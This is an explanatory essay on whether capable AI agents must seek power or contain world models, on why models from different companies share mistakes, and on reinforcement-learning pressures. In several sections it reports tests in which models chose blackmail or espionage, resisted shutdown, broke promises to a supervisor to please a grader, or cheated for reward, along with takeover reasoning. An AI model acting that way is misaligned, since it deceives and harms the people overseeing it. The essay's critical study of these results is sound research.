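Suppose an AI's only goal is to make one paperclip, and it has made one and is 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists. Bostrom imagined such a machine taking over the world to check. If success is worth 1 to it and failure 0, it should attempt takeover only if its chance of success is above 99.9%. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, and would get just 1% of what it wants peacefully, should try if its chance is above 1%. But success is worth less to an AI that dislikes the means, such as lying or killing. If it dislikes the necessary violence so much that it would prefer the peaceful option to a successful takeover, it should not try even if success is certain.

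Carlsmith concludes that the classic argument depends heavily on the assumption that some AIs could take over very easily and in many different ways. If success is almost certain, it hardly matters how bad failure would be. If there are many routes, a capable AI can probably find one that avoids whatever its training has taught it to dislike. With a lower chance of success or fewer routes, whether the AI tries to take over depends on the details of its goals.

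This is the best reply to the sceptics, and it agrees with what Tarsney found about absolute power. It accommodates Gallow and Sharadin's point that the drawbacks of seeking power matter, and it describes when those drawbacks would become small. Whether any AI will meet those conditions depends on its abilities and on everyone else's defences.

Carlsmith also accepts that facts about "most" goals matter less once developers can influence which goals an AI gets. He credits Ben Garfinkel with the comparison that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but this is no reason to expect factory-built cars to fail. He thinks it is an open question whether developers can shape an AI's goals as reliably as a factory assembles a car.

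### Which kind of necessity?

Not every agent needs to seek power. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail if it stopped to gather resources or improve itself. An agent whose only goal is to be shut down would have no reason to stay on.

Some goals require certain kinds of power. An agent can't calculate as many digits of pi as possible unless it keeps running, and more computers will always let it calculate more. This requirement comes from the open-ended goal, not from intelligence alone, so whether capable agents will seek power depends more on how often developers build agents with such goals than on how many such goals are possible.

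For a much wider range of goals, more power is useful if gaining it has no downside. The mathematics supports this part of the thesis best. It doesn't show that seeking power is necessary in practice, because an agent that doesn't seek extra power may do its task just as well once we count the time and risk of seeking it.

The argument doesn't show that we should expect trained systems to seek power. To show that, we would need evidence about the goals they learn and the opportunities they have. Self-preserving behaviour in existing models is evidence of this kind, though models with similar training don't count as independent cases. But power-seeking doesn't have to be necessary, or even typical, to be dangerous. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

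## Can a theorem show that every capable agent needs a certain structure?

A program that always finds the largest number in a list has to read every number, because any number it skipped might have been the largest. This proof covers every such program, including those nobody has written, so there is no need to survey existing programs or check whether their programmers copied one another.

Some theorems about agents show that anything that meets a performance condition must have a certain structure. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) calls them selection theorems. A selection theorem has to hold for every agent that meets its condition, whereas the power-seeking theorem only counted the goals that favour an action.

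The condition matters as much as the conclusion. If the program has to be right only 99% of the time, and the numbers are in random order, it can skip one number in a list of 100. We therefore need to know whether real agents meet the theorem's condition, and exactly how the theorem defines the structure.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt at such a proof is the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). A regulator is anything that responds to a changing system in order to control an outcome, as a thermostat does. In their setup, the system's state and the regulator's response together determine the outcome. A regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures unpredictability and is zero if the outcome is always the same.

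Suppose that in one state of the system, a regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. It could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing whichever of A and B is more common overall, so it can't be optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome. It needs only one of them, so the simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response to each state.

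Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its responses are a function of the system's states. This is a very weak sense of "model". As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, the function can assign the same response to every state. For example, suppose closing a valve stops the flow through a pipe at any pressure. A regulator that always keeps the valve closed is optimal, so it counts as a model of the pressure even though it has no information about the pressure.

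A predictable outcome also doesn't have to be a good one. A greenhouse controller that reliably kills every plant has achieved minimal entropy.

In the proof, the regulator responds directly to the true state of the system, so it never has to infer that state from incomplete evidence. Making such inferences is the main reason to have a model. Conant and Ashby also admit that some optimal regulators are not models, and say only that these are unnecessarily complex. So even a model in their weak sense isn't strictly necessary.

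The title makes a much stronger claim than this, and people still repeat it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) says the theorem shows that a regulator must have a model, but denies that having one makes the regulator conscious. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports criticism of the theorem's loose definitions, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) says its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

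### Wentworth's repair

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth asks when a regulator must store a model internally. His answer assumes that the regulator receives information in two stages and has to decide what to keep between them.

Suppose a forecaster reads her instruments in the morning and leaves a note for a colleague, who will be offered a bet on rain in the afternoon. If the bet is sure to be at even odds, the forecaster only has to write whether rain is more likely than not. If the bet could be at any odds, she has to write the probability of rain, because for any two different probabilities, there are odds at which the colleague should accept the bet in one case and refuse it in the other. She will leave out everything else, such as the barometer reading, if the note has to be as short as possible.

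Wentworth's theorem has four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Some information arrives early, and the regulator has to keep it until it decides.
- Storage is costly, so it keeps as little as it can.
- Later information can pose enough different problems that any difference in what the early data imply about the system will matter in at least one of them.

Under these conditions, the regulator stores information equivalent to the probabilities it should assign to the system's possible states given the early data, so it has a model of the system in a much more ordinary sense of the word.

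The theorem's conclusion depends on its conditions. If the forecaster had unlimited paper, she could copy down every reading and leave her colleague to do the calculation later. The note would then contain the information needed for a model, but not the model. Trained AI systems seldom make optimal decisions or store only the minimum information needed, so the theorem describes them only approximately at best.

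### Agents that adapt to changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) requires an agent to cope with change rather than regulate perfectly. A causal model describes which things influence which, and how strongly. The theorem concerns an agent that observes some facts, makes a decision and receives a score. Someone then intervenes in the environment and tells the agent what has changed, but doesn't let it retrain.

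Their main example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. A doctor who knows only that fever and infection go together might take a normal temperature as a sign of recovery, even if the treatment lowers fevers without curing the infection. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment, the infection and the fever affect one another.

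Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent's decisions remain optimal after every intervention of a certain kind, someone could reconstruct the causal model of its environment from those decisions alone. The method is to mix two interventions in varying proportions and find the proportion at which the agent changes its decision. If the agent scores slightly below the best possible, the errors in the reconstruction are roughly proportional to the shortfall. The reconstructed model includes everything that influences the score, except in some finely tuned environments. They also proved the converse, that a good causal model is enough to make good decisions after such interventions.

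This robustness is demanding because the agent has to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. That assumption fits a doctor making a diagnosis, but not an agent that edits files or moves around a room. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such agents.

### Agents that pursue many goals

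Richens and colleagues proved a similar theorem in 2025 for agents that act repeatedly. It varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. The set-up is a Markov decision process, as in the power-seeking theorem, but without rewards. It has three parts:

- **The environment** offers at least two actions, and their effects have fixed probabilities. The agent can always see the current state, and it can get from any state to any other.
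- **A goal** is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state next or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
- **The failure rate**, δ, limits how far the agent may fall short. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

In this theorem, a world model is an estimate of the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Richens and colleagues show how to recover these probabilities by giving the agent goals and watching only its first action.

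Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. An investigator doesn't know this figure but can give the robot goals. The robot can meet each goal by either turning on a red light and then having the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or turning on a green light and then having it open more than k times. The robot can't change how often the door opens, so its best strategy is to pick the more likely result.

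| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Green |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Green |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Green |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |

A perfect robot switches from green to red when k reaches 3. From that switch alone, the investigator can work out that the door opens between about 26% and 36% of the time. With 100 pushes per goal, a switch at 30 would narrow the range to 29.6–30.6%.

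Now suppose the robot has a failure rate of 50%. It can choose the less likely result as long as that result is at least half as likely as the other. Either light is acceptable when k is 2 or 3, so the robot may first choose red when k is 2, 3 or 4. Dividing that value by ten gives the investigator an estimate of 20%, 30% or 40%.

In general, if p is the true probability and q is the estimate, Richens and colleagues proved that

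|q − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

In the example, n is 21, because each push counts as two subgoals (pushing the door and getting the right result) and the light adds one more. The formula guarantees an error of at most about 0.14 for the perfect robot and 0.20 for the robot with a failure rate of 50%. The guarantee improves with longer goals. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success on goals with 2,001 subgoals would still reveal p to within 0.05.

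The result does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Suppose the robot only has to get the door open on its next move, and can push on the left or the right. It needs to know which side works better, but not how well either works. If both sides work equally well, any choice is optimal, whether the door opens 1% of the time or 99%. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of such an agent can't be used to narrow down the probability.

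### Do real agents meet the conditions?

The goals in the proof are close to being questions about probabilities, so a robot that always picks the likelier number of openings must have information about how often the door opens. The theorem shows that a fairly small set of such goals is enough to reveal the whole environment, which isn't obvious. But it doesn't show that an agent needs the same information for the tasks people usually give it.

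The theorem also assumes an unusual environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Such an agent can't permanently break anything or be shut down for good, so the theorem excludes the situations that the power-seeking theorem was about.

Real agents also tend to be very good at some tasks and hopeless at others. The guarantee depends on an agent's worst failure rate across goals, so it disappears if the agent fails completely at even one. Richens and colleagues tested whether the method still works in that case, using a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, but for goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000.

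This is good evidence that the method can tolerate some failures, but not that agents develop world models without being designed to. These agents were designed to learn an explicit model of the environment and plan with it, though the recovery method had no access to that model.

The theorem is weakest for rare events. If an action causes an accident once in 1,000 times, and the agent is perfect on goals of depth 201, the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most about 0.003, which is three times the probability of the accident. An agent could satisfy the theorem's condition and have no useful information about the accident.

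*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the original assumptions, that the agent never acts at random and that it can see the whole state. The extension requires a failure rate below 50%, because an agent that chose between the red and green lights by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also proved a version that needs only goals with a choice between two sequences, whereas the original proof used goals with a great many sequences.

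Cifuentes points out that, oddly, the extension applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. Because the goals have no time limit, a blind robot could wander at random until it had pushed the door ten times. Its only real decision would be which light to turn on at the start, and for that it would have to know how often the door opens. If the goals referred to what the robot observes instead of the true state, the robot could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that penalising delay might make the result false.

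*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, then trains a language model to simulate the environments in which agents work. Such a simulator may be useful, but the theorem is a poor reason to build one. An agent that meets the theorem's condition already has the information, and the theorem doesn't show that the agent needs a separate part to hold it.

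### What does it mean to contain a model?

Suppose a huge table lists the best first action for every goal the investigator could set. Anyone with the table could recover the probability that the door opens, so by the standard of the 2025 theorem, the table contains a world model. But no entry represents that probability, and nothing uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They say they have proved that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it in any particular way.

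Some definitions of a model are weaker still. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with apparently no model. It proves that an observer can nevertheless interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The theorem doesn't rule out other interpretations, and the paper suggests that one with a simpler model may sometimes make more sense. Wentworth gives a similar example from biology in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). Biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as keeping an internal model of the world, although their own mathematical models of it are simple. If every successful regulator has a model in this sense, finding that a regulator has one teaches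 us nothing about how it has to work.

Researchers have to look inside an agent to show that it has a model as an identifiable part. Richens and Everitt discuss an experiment in which researchers found an internal representation of the board position in a language model trained to predict legal moves in the game Othello. When the researchers altered this representation, the language model's predictions changed to fit the new position, even for positions unlike those in its training. This is good evidence that it had a representation of the board and used it. But the evidence comes from one trained model, so it can't show that every good Othello player needs such a part.

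The theorems therefore cover every agent that meets their conditions, but they show only that these agents have a model in a weak sense. Experiments can show that a system has a model in a stronger sense, but only for the systems that researchers have examined. No result discussed here shows that every agent meeting certain conditions has a model in the stronger sense.

The term "world model" is also vague, so two researchers can agree that capable agents need world models and have different structures in mind. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that people use the term for video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of model. Richens and colleagues reserve it for something that predicts the effects of actions, so a representation of the current Othello board wouldn't qualify by itself.

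### Natural abstractions

Wentworth has also proposed that many different kinds of mind will come to use roughly the same high-level concepts if they learn about the same world. Under this "natural abstraction hypothesis", an AI would probably have a concept of a tree much like ours, because the concept reflects how the world is organised and not just how people think.

But two models can make exactly the same predictions by different internal means. A latent is a quantity that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts can be translated into another's. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two sets of observations. Each agent's latent meets a condition called mediation, which means that it accounts for the whole connection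 between the two sets. In Reichenbach's terms, it screens off one set from the other.

A natural latent also meets a condition called redundancy, which means that either set of observations is enough to work it out. For example, consider two well-separated portions of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Measuring either portion gives almost exactly the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. It is also a mediator, because once we know the temperature, the movements of the molecules in one portion give us almost no further information about those in the other.

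Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediating latent Bob uses. The idea behind the proof is that Alice's latent is information that both sets of observations contain. Bob's latent accounts for everything that connects the two sets, so it has to include that information.

They also proved that no other latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use either set of observations as his latent, because once he knows one set, there is nothing left to explain about the connection. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each set alone is enough to determine her latent.

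The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In one example, Carol has a coin with an unknown bias, which is equally likely to have any value. She tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias, which fully explains the connection between the batches, leaves an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about that majority.

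Many familiar concepts don't meet the conditions. Suppose Alice explains the correlation between students' marks in two exams by their ability. One exam doesn't determine ability precisely, so ability isn't a natural latent. Bob could use the first mark as his latent and make the same predictions, but he couldn't work out from it what Alice means by a student's ability. An exact natural latent exists only if each set of observations determines the same quantity and the sets are independent given that quantity.

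Real models may fail the other conditions too. Two AI systems with different training data or abilities won't make identical predictions. They may not divide the world into the same sets of observations, and both may lack an internal quantity that accounts for the whole connection between those sets. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that even if a translation exists, two agents would still have to do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which latents.

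The theorem also doesn't prove that minds will converge on natural latents, though Wentworth and Lorell suggest why they might. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the connection, so it should suit a system with limited capacity. It can also be worked out from either source, which should help a system cope with missing data. These are plausible reasons to expect natural latents to be common, and such constraints might make them practically necessary for some systems. But although a natural latent is necessary to guarantee translation, Bob can predict accurately with a latent that isn't natural.

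When two agents both use natural latents for the same observations, each agent's latent is a function of the other's, but the theorem doesn't determine how either agent encodes its latent. One might store the temperature of a gas as a single number, and the other as a pattern spread across thousands of numbers. Their concepts would be equivalent, but a direct comparison of the two encodings might show little resemblance.

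## Why do models from different companies behave alike and make the same mistakes?

Two language models can agree on a correct answer simply because it is correct. Shared mistakes need another explanation, so they are more useful for finding hidden connections between models.

### Shared mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice.

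Random choice accounts for 33 of the 60 points of agreement on HELM, and the other 27 are 40% of the 67 points possible above chance. If we use 0.4 as the correlation in the formula for the effective number of cases, the wrong answers of the 71 models provide about as much evidence as those of 2.4 independent models.

But this could happen even if the models had nothing to do with one another. Suppose that on each question, three-quarters of the models that get it wrong choose the same wrong answer, while the rest split evenly between the other two. Two models that err independently will then agree 59% of the time, almost exactly the HELM average. There must still be a reason why models from different companies favor the same wrong answer. The mistake may be common in every company's training text, or it may be one that any half-informed reader would make. Comparing the models with people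 who got the same questions wrong would help to distinguish these explanations.

Tempting wrong answers don't explain why some pairs of models agree more than others. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher if the same company had made both models, and 7.6 points higher if both had the same base architecture. On HELM, a shared company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered much more there, with predicted agreement 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

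One pair that stands out is Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, which gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Those questions were about 22% of the total. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two models are related, but agreement this close on thousands of mistakes is much easier to explain if the models share an origin than if they were developed separately.

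Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that better models make more similar mistakes. Their measure removes the agreement we would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get half of a set of four-option questions right. If they are independent, they will both be right 25% of the time and choose the same wrong answer 8% of the time, so we expect them to agree on 33% of the questions. If they actually agree on 60%, their similarity is 0.4. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

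Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions they used. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty can't be the main reason. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, so this training may be one source of the similarity.

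Faulty answer keys may be another reason that models seem to make the same mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of the questions in a test, and models answer those questions correctly. Those questions make up 4% of the apparent mistakes of a model that scores 50%, but 20% of the apparent mistakes of a model that scores 90%. Better models would then seem to share more of their mistakes, even though their answers to those questions were correct. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. If the models had chosen at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, depending on the question. The key should be checked for errors on questions where every model gives the same "wrong" answer.

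Shared mistakes also matter when companies use one model to mark another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. Agreement among such judges is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than agreement among judges whose mistakes are independent.

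### Similar answers to open questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied requests that have no single correct answer, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail, collecting 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests. To compare the answers' meanings, they used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, with similar meanings producing similar lists.

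The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Some answers shared whole phrases. When asked to advertise a range of phone cases, for example, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used "sleek, without compromising". Jiang and colleagues suggested that companies might share data sources or train on text written by other models, but they did not establish the cause.

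Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two advertisements for phone cases will resemble each other more than an advertisement resembles a poem, even if their ideas are different. They therefore compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20–32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. The request therefore explains part of the similarity, but some remains unexplained.

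Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, one calling time a river and the other calling it a weaver. In the responses that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, 90% used the river and 3% used weaving. In a new test of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 81% of responses used the river. The models therefore agreed on one idea even more than the original description suggested, but answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics in the new test.

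Neither study compared the models with people, who have also described time as a river for centuries. Wenger and Kenett, whom Kim and colleagues cite, did compare models with people on creative tasks, and found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than people's answers did.

The models can produce metaphors for time other than the river. Some of their answers compared it to a pickpocket, a glacier or a candle, and Schaeffer and colleagues made the answers more varied just by rewording the request. The models share a default, much as people who can count in any base usually count in tens.

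### Harmful behaviour in tests

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models, including its own and others from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The models acted as agents in simulated scenarios and met obstacles to their goals. According to Anthropic's account, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when their goals required it. Anthropic knew of no such case outside tests.

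The finding shows that the problem was not specific to one company's training. But "sometimes" is a loose form of agreement, because it covers both a model that blackmails in 1 of 100 trials and one that does so in 90. The same researchers also wrote all the scenarios, and designed them so that a harmful act would serve the model's goal. We learn less about the range of conditions that lead to harmful acts from testing sixteen models in the same few scenarios than we would from testing a few models in many unrelated ones.

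The behaviour looks like instrumental convergence, but it could also be imitation. Language models learn from a lot of fiction and commentary about machines that turn on people, and a model placed in a similar situation may continue the story in the usual way. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion. That doesn't rule out imitation, because a model imitating a scheming machine would also produce strategic reasoning.

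To separate the two explanations, researchers have to vary either the usefulness of the harmful act or the stories in the training text, and hold the other fixed. A model's behaviour should change when the act stops being useful if the model is reasoning about means and ends, and when the stories change if it is imitating. Comparing 16 finished models on scenarios where the harmful act is both useful and familiar can't tell the explanations apart.

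The shutdown tests by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, have a similar problem. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Schlatter and colleagues told models, partway through a series of questions, that asking for the next one would trigger a script to shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

Some models resisted shutdown in tests, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* notes that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also asks whether such tests can support the much stronger claim that future systems will resist shutdown when the result would be catastrophic.

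Researchers at Google DeepMind replied to Palisade that ambiguous instructions explained the result. A model told to finish a set of questions and warned of a shutdown might reasonably interpret this to mean that the questions mattered more to its user. On this view, models from different companies acted alike because they received the same unclear instructions. The original test counts a model as resisting if it keeps running, whether it does so because it interprets its instructions this way or to protect a goal of its own against its user's wishes. Only the second case would support the fear that capable agents will seek power.

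### Learning from text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested imitation directly by changing the text models were trained on. They trained four versions of a fairly small language model with 6.9 billion parameters. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same kind of text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

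They then gave each version 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one acceptable and one harmful. The harmful action would be useful for many goals because it let the AI, for example, avoid shutdown or gain resources. The invented documents described situations similar to 2,671 of the scenarios. They held out the other 1,503, so none of the documents matched them.

| Training text | Harmful choices, matching scenarios | Harmful choices, held-out scenarios |
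|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Training text about AI clearly affects models' choices, and the documents about good behaviour have an especially large effect. The models were trained on thousands of documents for each matching scenario, but the drop to 6% on held-out scenarios means they did more than memorise answers. The evidence that documents about bad behaviour make models worse is less consistent. Removing text about AI reduced harmful choices on both sets of scenarios, but adding documents about bad behaviour made a difference only on the matching ones.

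The version trained on little text about AI still chose the harmful action in 31% of the matching scenarios. It may have worked out that the action was useful, or it may have been imitating ambitious people, since the filter left in most text about them. It may also have been partly guessing, as pure guessing would score 50%. The experiment varied the text but not the usefulness of the harmful action, so it can show that imitation matters but not how much of the rest is reasoning.

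Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same further training, meant to make them helpful and safe. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action in 34% of matching scenarios, and the version trained on good examples did so in 9%. The version trained on bad examples ended up choosing it less often than the ordinary one, which we wouldn't expect if the models simply imitated their training text. One possible reason is that later training can target bad behaviour more easily when a model has seen it early on.

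Companies train on overlapping collections of web text, so the same stories about AI could make their models misbehave in the same ways. It is still unknown whether this happened in the Anthropic and Palisade tests. Tice and colleagues trained each version of their models only once, and the models were too small to carry out long plans. Larger models that reason through a problem before acting may depend less on what they have read about AI, or they may be better at imitating the AIs in those stories.

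### Traits that pass between related models

Models can also acquire traits from text that never mentions those traits. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to act obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a "student" model on those numbers alone. The student sometimes developed a preference for cats too. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also showed it in a small Qwen model.

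The trait passed from teacher to student when both had started from the same model. This could help explain why models in the same family are similar, including when several companies have built them from one published model. An investigator who searched the student's training data for mentions of cats would find none and might wrongly conclude that the student had developed the trait independently.

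Subliminal learning does much less to explain why models that companies trained from scratch behave alike. It may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. If that is right, we shouldn't expect the effect every time one model learns from another's output. Unrelated models can still copy each other in the ordinary way, because a student model can learn a habit from text that plainly shows it.

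### What reinforcement learning favours

Frontier companies all use reinforcement learning, which may also push their models in the same direction. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developers intended or by working out what the grader, the process that scores it, will reward. The results look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second approach reward-seeking and presents a way to detect it.

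The researchers fine-tuned copies of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish the task only by breaking that promise. They repeated this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

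The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing had little effect on it, while those about a grader that rewards honesty nearly stopped the behavior.

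Højmark and colleagues also tested questions of style that have no right answer, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the model sided with the grader more often as training went on. Its choices changed much less when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and European law.

Of these tests, this one comes closest to separating reasoning from imitation. The documents described what the grader rewards but were written to avoid showing any model acting on that knowledge, so they gave the model no example to copy. The early and late versions had the same pretraining, so stories in the pretraining text can't by themselves explain why the late version responded more strongly. But reinforcement learning might still have strengthened a character that the model first learned from those stories.

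The test can't determine whether a model seeks the grader's approval as a final goal or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its goals. Only seeking approval as a means would be an example of instrumental convergence.

Evidence from two other models suggests that the same pressure can affect models from different companies. Højmark and colleagues compared ordinary versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 with versions that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests for reward. On one question of coding style, learning what the grader preferred shifted the ordinary gpt-oss model's choices by 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86. For Kimi, the shifts were 2 and 15 points. Both models changed in the same direction but by very different amounts, so a model's response to this pressure also depends on its starting point or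 the details of its training.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward. The forum post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model.

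An invented example shows why variety could matter. Suppose a model starts out 1,000 times as likely to use a trick that suits one environment as to ask what the grader wants. Each round of training doubles its tendency to use whatever worked in that round. After 20 rounds in one environment, both tendencies have doubled 20 times, so the trick is still 1,000 times as likely. If the model instead spends two rounds in each of ten environments, each with its own trick, then each trick doubles only twice. Asking what the grader wants works in all of them, so it doubles 20 times and ends up about 260 times as likely as any one trick.

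The same arithmetic favours any strategy that works everywhere, including an honest effort to do what the user asked. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over honest effort only where the grader rewards something the user didn't want. Companies whose graders make similar errors would therefore give their models similar bad habits, even if they shared no data or code. The models' agreement would then come from a common incentive, as it did for the five teams whose customers all insisted on the same design.

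Reinforcement learning doesn't always seem to have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, or this smaller study may have missed it. If the result holds up, reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model more of a reward-seeker, and developers could look for the differences in training that prevented it.

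## Are models' internal representations becoming more similar?

Models that behave alike may represent their inputs differently, so researchers also compare the patterns of numbers inside the models. In 2024, four researchers at MIT argued that these patterns become more alike as models improve, even between a model trained only on pictures and one trained only on text.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

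*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that models with different training data and objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. Pictures and text are like the shadows, and a model that learns from enough of them might come to represent what cast them.

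Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. They counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each model could solve, then checked how similarly the models arranged 1,000 photographs in their internal representations. The models that solved the most tasks arranged the photographs in similar ways, while the weak models differed from one another. But these were far from 78 independent cases, because 49 of the models were small networks of one design, trained by one method on different sets of images.

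The second experiment compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, and the vision models varied in size and training method. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. CLIP models matched the language models more closely than other vision models did, which is less surprising because CLIP models learn from pictures and captions together.

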